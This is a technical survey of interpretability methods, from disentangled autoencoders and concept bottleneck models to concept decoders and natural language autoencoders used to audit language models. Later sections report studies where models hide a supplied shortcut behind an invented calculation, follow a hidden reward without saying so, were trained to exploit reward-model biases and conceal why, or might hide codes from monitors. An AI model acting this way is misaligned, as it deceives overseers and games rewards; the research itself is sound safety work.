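In 2017, Higgins and colleagues introduced β-VAE, a variational autoencoder that puts extra weight on the rate penalty by setting β, which corresponds to λ in the variational objective, greater than 1. On simple pictures, some of their models developed one component for an object's horizontal position, another for its size and so on, although nobody had labelled these factors. Researchers call such a representation disentangled, which is the "separated" sense of legible.

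The invariance argument doesn't rule this out, because β-VAE doesn't minimize mutual information over all possible encoders. Its encoder adds noise to each component independently and sets how much each one gets, which favours certain axes.

Suppose the two factors are an object's position, where small errors spoil the reconstruction, and its brightness, where they hardly matter. Counting every term that grows with the noise, a noise variance of v adds 8v nats to the loss if it affects position and 0.5v if it affects brightness. The rate penalty also charges −½ ln v per component for precision. With a weight of 1 on the penalty, the best choices are:

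| Code | Noise variances | Cost of noise | Cost of precision | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per component | 1/16 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1/8.5 and 1/8.5 | 1.00 | 2.14 | 3.14 |

The separated code can send position precisely and brightness roughly. In the rotated code, noise on either component affects both factors, so the encoder must encode both components precisely. The separated code therefore has a 0.75-nat advantage in training. If errors in the two factors were penalized equally, the rotation would make no difference.

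In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) traced the effect to this independent noise, which they argued pulls the axes towards those of principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. These directions don't match the factors a person would name unless the data happen to vary that way.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

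Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a general limit in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions, infinitely many reversible functions make every component depend on every factor yet leave the joint distribution of the components unchanged. The construction extends the Gaussian example by stretching each factor until its distribution is normal, rotating the result, and then undoing the stretching.

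Each of these mixtures, with a suitably adjusted rule for drawing the pictures, produces the same images as the original factors, and equally often. No method can therefore distinguish the mixtures from the original factors using the images alone unless it makes further assumptions. A method can succeed if its assumptions happen to suit the data, as β-VAE sometimes does.

The same researchers then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods related to β-VAE on seven sets of images with known factors. They varied the strength of the penalty and repeated each setting with 50 random seeds. The seed and the penalty strength mattered more than the method, and a lucky run with a poor setting could beat an unlucky run with a good one. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels, and no consistent evidence that more separated representations let a later model learn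 from fewer examples.

The theorem does not rule out methods that make stronger assumptions. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, of which at most one is Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover the factors up to their order and scale. It would recover tense and number from their sum and difference, because the components are independent only along the original axes. It does not work on the theorem's mixtures, because stretching makes them nonlinear.

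Sparsity can also identify the axes. Suppose two factors are each independently present 10% of the time. A code with one factor per component has on average 0.2 active components. After a 45-degree rotation, both components are active whenever either factor is present, and the average rises to 0.38. A penalty on activity therefore favours the separated code, and sparse autoencoders are based on this principle.

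Weak labels are another option. In later work, Locatello and others used pairs of images that share some factors, without specifying which ones. If only the lighting differs within a pair, a code that separates the factors changes in one component, while a rotated code changes in several. Each of these remedies depends on an assumption about the data, and someone still has to name the components it separates.

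### Training components to match names

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, start with the names. Engineers choose a list of concepts and collect training examples with labels for each concept as well as for the final answer. In the CUB collection of bird photographs, the answer is the species, and the concepts describe features such as the shape of the beak. One network predicts the concepts from the image, and a second, usually small, network predicts the species from those predictions. The loss is

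$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(y,\hat y) + \alpha \sum_j \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(c_j,\hat c_j),$$

where $c_j$ is the correct value of concept j and α is the weight on the concepts. In joint training, both networks learn together from this loss. In independent training, the second network learns from the correct concept labels, and engineers connect it to the first only afterwards.

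The labels solve the rotation problem, because a component that mixes two concepts predicts each of them badly. They also let a person correct the model. If the model scores "hooked beak" at 0.3 but an ornithologist can see that the beak is hooked, she can overwrite the score and rerun the second network.

The number she should enter is less obvious. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite value inside the network, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The usual practice is to enter the 95th percentile of the component's values for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

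Their main criticism is that the concept loss does nothing to prevent leakage. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.

### How a concept score leaks the answer

Suppose a model has to tell four equally common birds apart, and its only concept is "hooked beak". Joint training could settle on these scores:

| Bird | Hooked beak? | Score |
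|---|---|---|
| Eagle | Yes | 0.98 |
| Parrot | Yes | 0.90 |
| Sparrow | No | 0.10 |
| Duck | No | 0.02 |

Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no. The concept supplies only 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the bird. The exact score supplies both, and the second network can learn to map 0.90 to "parrot".

The concept loss penalises this only slightly. It averages 0.063 nats here, and would average 0.020 if the two birds in each pair had the same score (0.98 or 0.02). The leak lowers the label loss by 0.69 nats, because the model no longer has to guess between two birds. Joint training therefore favours the leak unless α is above about 16. If the scores were 0.98 and 0.97 for the hooked beaks, and 0.02 and 0.03 for the others, α would have to be above 135.

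The leak also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a parrot a score of 0.3 for "hooked beak". The ornithologist marks the beak as hooked, the software replaces the score with the 95th percentile, 0.98, and the model answers "eagle". Her correction was right, but the score also encoded the species, and the new value corresponds to the wrong one.

Passing on only rounded ("hard") concepts removes the decimals, but earlier studies cited in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* found that hard concepts leak information too. With many concepts, a systematic pattern of small errors could identify a species.

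### A penalty on whatever the concept doesn't explain

Almudévar and colleagues add a bottleneck to each component. They penalize $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$, the information the component carries about the image beyond its concept. This penalty is zero for a component that encodes only its concept, such as "hooked". An ordinary rate penalty would also penalize information about the concept itself.

As in the variational bottleneck, the encoder adds noise and a KL divergence gives an upper bound on the information. The difference is that the reference distribution depends on the concept. For a yes/no concept, it is centred on 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", with variance 1. If the encoder's own noise has the same variance and its output before the noise is f, the penalty for a "yes" is

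$$\tfrac12 (f-3)^2 \text{ nats}.$$

Suppose the encoder places eagles at 3.5 and parrots at 2.5. The penalty is only 0.125 nats each, but the noise makes the two overlap, so even the best reader tells them apart 69% of the time. At 5 and 1, a reader would be right 98% of the time, but the penalty would be 2 nats each. Without noise, a reader could tell them apart by a tiny difference, like the one between the scores of 0.98 and 0.97. The penalty also makes corrections simpler, because a person can enter 3 or −3, the values the encoder has learned to produce.

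To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors out of the list of concepts. They then trained classifiers to predict each omitted factor, first from the correct concepts alone and then from the concepts and components together. The leakage score is how much adding the components reduces uncertainty about the factor, as a percentage of the factor's entropy.

The test used three sets of photographs and two sets of images with controlled factors, MPI3D and Shapes3D. For MPI3D and Shapes3D, the task was to name an object's shape. Each cell gives the results for an ordinary concept bottleneck, a weak penalty and a strong penalty, in that order.

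| Images | Leakage (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 10.7 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 92.7 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 / 2.5 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 18.5 / 18.0 / 17.6 | 73.8 / 72.4 / 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 77.6 / 78.3 / 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 / 1.0 / 0.7 | 91.1 / 90.6 / 88.7 |

Concept accuracy stayed within half a point of the ordinary model's. The drop in task accuracy is mostly expected, because the researchers chose concepts that don't determine the answer. A model that used only those concepts would often have to guess, so the ordinary models' near-perfect scores on MPI3D and Shapes3D are evidence of leakage.

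The penalty clearly works on the controlled images, but the evidence from photographs is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty reduced accuracy by 3.3 points and leakage by less than one point. CUB and AwA2 had little measured leakage to remove. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied images.

Their leakage score can also miss a leak. On Shapes3D, the model with the weak penalty classified every shape correctly. The concepts alone don't determine the shape, as the 30.1% accuracy under the strong penalty suggests, so the components must have fully encoded it. But the leakage score was only 2.5%, because it tested for the floor and wall colours and not for the shape.

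A more flexible design, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a vector instead of one number. On MPI3D it leaked more (43.2%) than a network with no concept training (35.0%). The vector evidently has room for information other than the concept.

The researchers then corrected more and more concepts by hand on the three sets of photographs. In ordinary concept bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, as in the parrot example. Models with a weak or medium penalty generally improved the most, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little, corrections affected them almost identically.

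### A penalty on everything the concepts carry

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* describes a less targeted penalty. Its objective, which training maximizes, is

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C),$$

where Z is an earlier layer, C is the layer of predicted concepts and β is 0.5 in the main experiments. The last term charges for all the information the concepts carry about the image, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

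In theory, this objective still allows the leak in the bird example, because an extra bit that identifies the species adds 1 to I(C;Y) and subtracts only 0.5 through the penalty. The objective discourages information that is useless for the answer, while the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues also discourages useful information if it lies outside the concept. That may explain why accuracy generally fell in their experiments but often rose in the experiments with this objective.

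On CUB, the new objective improved the accuracy of every type of concept bottleneck tested, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. For the standard type with joint training and soft scores, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, still far below the 91.9% of a network without concepts. On AwA2, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3.

Leakage also fell. The researchers scored it by how much information one component contains about the other concepts, beyond what the true concepts share. This score should detect some leaks of information about the species, because knowing the species helps to predict a bird's other features. On CUB, the score fell from 4.69 to 2.00 for the standard type. For hard concepts with independent training, the change from 3.77 to 3.58 was well within the variation between runs.

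Corrections also helped more with the penalty. Averaged over different numbers of corrected concept groups, the penalty raised the standard model's accuracy on CUB from 54.4% to 65.6%. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced 64 of the concepts with random ones (32.1% without the penalty and 30.5% with it).

It isn't clear that compression caused these improvements. The researchers estimated the information in each layer and found that some ordinary models were more compressed than the versions with the penalty. They attribute this to ordinary models compressing indiscriminately and losing useful features. They also tried six values of β, the penalty's weight, and found no clear pattern. A penalty that worked by compression should normally have more effect as β increases. The versions with the penalty also differ slightly in design from the ordinary models, which could account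 for part of the gain.

### A language model with a concept layer

A strict bottleneck loses accuracy if its list of concepts is incomplete. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate component for whatever the concepts leave out, so that the named components can stay strict. The company Guide Labs has built a language model, Steerling-8B, on a similar plan. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of generating text strictly from left to right. All the results below are the company's own.

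To label the training text with concepts, Guide Labs first had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 500 million tags. The team grouped these into about 33,000 concepts, from broad subjects to matters of style, and trained another model to label the whole text.

The concept layer sits at the end of the network, between the transformer and the output head that turns each vector into scores for the next tokens. It splits the transformer's vector h into three parts:

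$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The named part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each of the 33,000 concepts. The unnamed part, $\hat u$, is a similar sum over about 100,000 features that the model learns on its own. The residual, ε, is what remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed features are active for each token.

The output head is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. If "sports" adds 2 to the score for *goal*, removing that term lowers the score by exactly 2. An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee this. But the guarantee covers only the final step, so it doesn't explain why the 8 billion parameters before it activated "sports".

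The layer is also not a bottleneck when the model is in use. The residual is defined as the difference between h and the other two parts, so adding all three always gives back h, and no information is lost. Guide Labs kept the residual but randomly dropped some of it during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to make the model rely more on its concepts. In smaller experiments, a version with no residual scored about 31% on HellaSwag, compared with 36% for the version that had one. Guessing gives 25%, so the version without a residual lost close to half of the improvement over guessing.

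Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the finished base model's output scores, but this figure counts unnamed features as well as named concepts. If named concepts contributed 0.5 to a score, unnamed features 6.5 and the residual 1, the figure would be 87.5%, even though named concepts made up only about 6% of the score. The figure therefore shows that the residual is fairly small, but it doesn't measure how much of the output a person can understand.

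The names also have limited support. A language model compared each concept's name with the tokens that its direction promotes most and gave an average of 3.77 out of 5. This tests what a concept does to the output, but not when it becomes active or what else its activation carries. The training labels apply to whole passages, and the loss combines the activations $k_t$ at the masked tokens of a passage as

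$$1 - \prod_t (1-k_t).$$

Activations of 0.5 at two tokens thus count as a 75% prediction that the concept is present, wherever in the passage those tokens are.

Guide Labs took some precautions against leakage. Early in training, the output head received the correct concepts instead of the predicted ones, as in independent training. The share of correct concepts fell to half by the end of the main training run and to zero in the next stage, when leakage became possible again. Another loss discourages correlation between the named and unnamed parts, but it can't detect extra information inside a named concept. Madsen and colleagues note that a "sports" component that also encodes gender would still give exact contributions, but its name would be incomplete. None of their four interpretability measures tests for this, though the method of hidden factors could.

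### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs claims that the concept layer imposes a small penalty that doesn't grow with scale. It tested this by training models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The fitted curves don't firmly establish the claim. In both designs tested, the models with concepts improved faster as computing power grew, so extending the curves would eventually put them ahead of the ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to a handicap in the smallest models. The list of concepts stays the same size, so it makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of one with 8 billion. The effect of these added parameters on a large model's abilities is harder to judge than their share of its size.

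The comparison for Steerling-8B itself is with other developers' models, which differ in data and design. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The six other models, released between 2023 and early 2025, averaged 57.8%, and the best of them, OLMo 2, reached 67.3%. Guide Labs stresses that these models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and five other models averaged 45.4% on a somewhat different set of tests. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer and how much to less training.

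The layer's exact contributions don't guarantee good control over the text either. To steer the model, Guide Labs adds a concept's direction to the vectors in earlier layers. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. Subtracting a concept could also make unrelated words more likely. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" did this for tokens such as *problem* and *breakpoints*, and the researchers had to block the effect separately.

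Extra training on steering improved its results. A language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 on quality and on how well they expressed the concept, and the researchers combined the two averages into one score. Steering scored 1.02 after the main run and 1.15 after the next stage, which included the extra training. Describing the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 after the main run.

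## Reading a finished language model through sparse concepts or text

Guide Labs trained a language model from scratch to give it a concept layer, but people who want to examine a model usually have a finished one. They can still record its activations, pass them through a bottleneck and train a second model on the output. The bottleneck is separate from the model under study, called the target model, and doesn't change its computation.

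A sparse autoencoder represents a language model's activations as a small number of active features, but someone still has to work out what those features imply about the model's behaviour. Two newer methods give part of that job to a language model. Predictive concept decoders answer questions from a short list of active concepts. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in English and test the description by rebuilding the activation from it.

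### Sixteen concepts per token

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions. For each token, the encoder takes the activation from layer 15, a vector of 4,096 numbers. As in a sparse autoencoder, it keeps only the highest-scoring directions, here 16, and turns their scores back into a vector.

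The decoder is a copy of the target with a small trainable add-on. It receives a row of these vectors followed by a question in English, and it outputs an answer. It doesn't receive the original activations or the text. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the same 16 concepts have to serve for any question.

Specifying which 16 directions are active takes about 196 bits, and their strengths take another 256 at 16 bits each. The total is under 1% of the activation's nominal 65,536 bits. But identifying the token takes only 17 bits, so the code could also hold the wording of the whole passage. The encoder's form probably limits the code more than the number of bits does, because a single linear layer has to express everything as a few directions from a fixed list.

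Training has two stages, the first of which uses ordinary web text and needs no labels. Each example has three segments of 16 tokens. The target model processes the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the second into a code, and the decoder predicts the third. The decoder receives only the code and the preceding tokens of the third segment. Without a countermeasure, nearly a third of the concepts became permanently inactive in a run of 72 million tokens. Huang and colleagues kept over 90% in use by shifting the directions of inactive concepts towards activations they already nearly matched.

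In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They trained on 78 attributes and tested on two others, age and gender.

### What the decoder can report

The main baseline was LatentQA, which has the same decoder but reads the complete activations. The concept decoder did much worse than LatentQA with little pretraining, but about as well from 36 million pretraining tokens on. A version whose encoder was a frozen sparse autoencoder did poorly, so the encoder and decoder evidently need to be trained together.

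Harder tests gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues used three kinds of jailbreak, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden instructions, and asked each decoder what the assistant was thinking about. They phrased the question three ways and reported the best score. When the prompt framed the instructions as part of a dream, the concept decoder mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time, and every other method scored below 30%. For a more complicated jailbreak, removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the concept decoder's score, so the 16 concepts had left out something the decoder could use.

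The concept decoder has the same architecture as LatentQA apart from its bottleneck, and both were trained on the same data, but the concept decoder did better on jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues suggest that training through the bottleneck made the decoder more sensitive to fine distinctions. If so, part of the benefit comes from how the decoder learned, and a person reading the concept list would not get that part.

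In another test, the target had to name a large prime number, and the prompt supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the target tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoders revealed the hint far more often than the target did. But they were reading activations from the user's message, which described the shortcut, so a decoder could succeed by repeating the prompt. The test therefore shows that the decoders could recover the hint, but it doesn't show that they detected the target using it.

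The concepts are no easier to name than those of a sparse autoencoder. Huang and colleagues had a language model describe each concept from the texts that activated it most, then measured how well the description predicted activity on new texts. Scores rose with training data but levelled off at around 100 million tokens, and sparse autoencoders with 50 active features went on to score higher. When the researchers injected a known concept into the target, the sparse autoencoder's features were also more often directly relevant.

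People can use the concept list to check surprising answers from the decoder. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cite the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder gave legal liability as the target's concern. In 48 of 50 cases, a concept whose description mentions legal contexts was strongly active. The same description mentions full stops, so the concept may be active on almost any sentence. The 48 of 50 figure means little without a count for harmless requests.

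A case about arithmetic is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues had earlier corrected this error by suppressing neurons related to dates. This is causal evidence that those neurons contribute to the error, but it doesn't test the decoder's concepts.

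*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay that accompanied the work, argues that sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. It proposes replacing the decoder with a person, or a model standing in for one. Training would then reward concepts for helping people answer questions instead of for helping another copy of Llama, as it does now.

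### Putting an activation into English

A natural language autoencoder replaces the concept list with a few paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to the company's Claude models. It uses two modified copies of the target:

- The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation z.
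- The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs an estimate of h.

Training minimizes the squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If that guess leaves an average error of 0.8 and the autoencoder leaves 0.24, the fraction is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

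The explanation is a summary representation made of words. With a vocabulary of 128,000, its maximum of about 500 tokens could in principle carry 8,500 bits. Ordinary prose carries much less, perhaps 1,500 bits at the 3 bits per token that Tarasov and colleagues measured for old books. Unusual wording can carry more, so training to reduce the loss can push explanations away from plain English.

Unmodified copies of the target don't work, because the target has never received an activation as an input token, so the verbalizer writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a supervised warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. Claude has no access to the activations, so these summaries are guesses from the text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summaries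 from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically brings the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4.

Both copies then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. In the open-model version, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If three explanations leave errors of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.21, only the last is better than the average of 0.26. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-start version. The variance explained rises roughly with the logarithm of training steps and ends at 0.6–0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

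Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design, which he called cycle-consistent activation oracles and posted in March 2026. The name refers to the oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025), which take an activation and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive, and write an answer. Chalnev warm-started his verbalizer by training it to answer questions about activations and predict nearby tokens. Training the original oracles requires examples with known answers, whereas an autoencoder needs only activations after the warm start.

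An oracle can also use the question to guess an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the problems of current oracles, and the paper's own changes improved accuracy only marginally. Asking repeatedly is a partial remedy. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that agreement among twenty answers gave the best-calibrated confidence when oracles had to name a secret word in free text.

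### Better reconstruction and better explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. They checked how much could be recovered from the explanations alone, using five kinds of task with known answers. Scores rose during reinforcement learning for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small. On classification questions, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score rose from 83% to 86%, so most of its performance came from the warm start. The researchers point out that a model given the original text would do well on all these tasks. The tests therefore compare stages of training and don't show that the explanations reveal anything hidden.

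In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for knowledge that the target has but can't report. (Mossing also worked on the original method.) They asked Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when given explanations of four to eight activations than when given the text. This is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but it doesn't settle whether the activations already contained the answer or the verbalizer had learned to work it out.

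Results on every test improved in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. By round 500, the explanations had become worse at revealing a book's period and the technique behind a mathematical answer, although reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these facts contribute little to reconstruction and are replaced by facts that contribute more. A detail that matters to an auditor may occupy only a small part of the vector.

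### Editing the explanation

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and see whether the target's output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the start of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, before the model had written the next one, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference, suitably scaled, to the target's activation at that position:

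$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z).$$

With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

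The added vector might simply have promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token of the prompt. Adding the resulting vector led the model to give more odd numbers than adding a random vector, although the edit had not introduced the word "odd". But the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public service.

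These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction that affects the target as expected. They are weaker evidence that the original explanation was right. A vector for "mouse instead of rabbit" might change the rhyme even if the verbalizer had never mentioned a rabbit. Making the same edit to an explanation from an unrelated text would help test this.

### Use in audits

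Anthropic uses the explanations mainly to form hypotheses about a model's behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples.

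Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. The researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as aware if any explanation referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in only one when judged by the model's own text. The rate based on explanations was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude by people who had agreed to share their data.

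A coding benchmark looks like a benchmark, so these explanations might describe the prompt and not what the model had recognized. Other checks help address this concern. When the researchers added a direction for evaluation awareness to the target's activations, awareness in the explanations rose, and when they subtracted it, awareness fell. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. The percentages themselves mean little, because the rule of counting awareness at any of 50 tokens is arbitrary. In one evaluation, where Claude has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed less awareness than the model's own text. Even the explanations for tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it, so a missing mention is poor evidence that the model is unaware.

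The auditing benchmark had a known answer because researchers had trained the behavior into the target, a version of Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason. An auditing agent built on another Claude model succeeded if it discovered that the target was knowingly exploiting such biases.

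Agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining text, because they quickly found the invented documents by searching for "reward model". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition.

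The gain is real, but the agents with the new tool still failed at least 85% of the time and didn't find significantly more of the target's odd habits. An earlier grading rule missed valid evidence, so the researchers extended it to credit evidence from a model's internals, but this change favours tools that produce such evidence. The choice of layer also mattered. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

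### The same loss with false text

Rotating a code leaves the information bottleneck objective unchanged, and changing what words mean can similarly leave the reconstruction error unchanged. For example, if the verbalizer always wrote "king" for activations about trains, the reconstructor could learn that "king" means trains. The loss does not require explanations to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the warm start and the penalty for departing from it to address this. In early runs without the warm start, some explanations degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved.

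In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much the results depend on the warm start. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method was somewhat robust to irrelevant statements in Claude's summaries. But when they started it from entirely implausible statements, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as usual even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible, so a good reconstruction score does not show that the text is accurate.

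The wording might also carry a hidden code. For example, the verbalizer might write "crimson" for French texts and "red" for English ones, and a person would read only about a colour. Rewriting every "crimson" as "red" would destroy the signal and make reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening explanations to two or three sentences reduced the variance explained more, as expected, because both remove content.

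*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reported the same result for one of the released autoencoders. When an uninvolved model paraphrased an explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from another activation's explanation. The systems tested so far therefore seem unlikely to use codes that depend on the exact choice of words. But paraphrasing preserves meaning, so an autoencoder that consistently wrote falsehoods, such as using "king" for trains, could still pass this test.

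There is some evidence that the reconstructor depends on patterns in the verbalizer's writing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave the reconstructor ordinary labels for sparse autoencoder features and found that its outputs almost always matched the features' directions very poorly. They describe their tests as unscientific, and short labels differ from the explanations used in training, but the result suggests that a correct English description isn't enough for the reconstructor.

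### How many of the claims are false

False claims are common in the explanations. For example, an explanation of text about Korean history might name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy for checking single claims. Because of this difference, the researchers expected training to reduce false claims, but the rate stayed roughly flat while the quality of the writing steadily declined.

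Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reran the recipe on three open models and also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic released. They reproduced the useful results. A language model given only a rerun's explanation picked the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But more than three-quarters of the claims in the explanations had no support in the text or contradicted it.

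That figure is an upper limit on how many statements are false, because a correct statement about what the model plans to write next would also count as unsupported. Still, many of the errors are clear. One text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but one explanation of it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These surnames are all wrong, but they resemble parts of the real one, so they may well help the reconstructor.

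In these reruns, false claims increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic found a flat rate. The two groups used different targets and graders, so both findings may be correct. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction and an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so these correlations don't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims.

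The Flow-NLA paper attributes part of the problem to how reconstruction rewards information. Suppose an activation points left, right, up or down with equal probability, and an explanation correctly says that it is horizontal. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't change and the explanation gets no reward. Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise using the text. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" indicates that the original pointed right, so the explanation is rewarded.

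| Target model | Released autoencoder | Rerun of the recipe | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support. Flow-NLA also had fewer writing defects, and its explanations were about as useful for classifying texts. Most of its claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that a richer reward doesn't guarantee that the text supports the claims or that the explanations describe the model's computation faithfully.

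Another option is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds of training in which a language model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged. This method also works only for claims that someone can check against the text, whereas auditors mostly want to know about the target's internal state.

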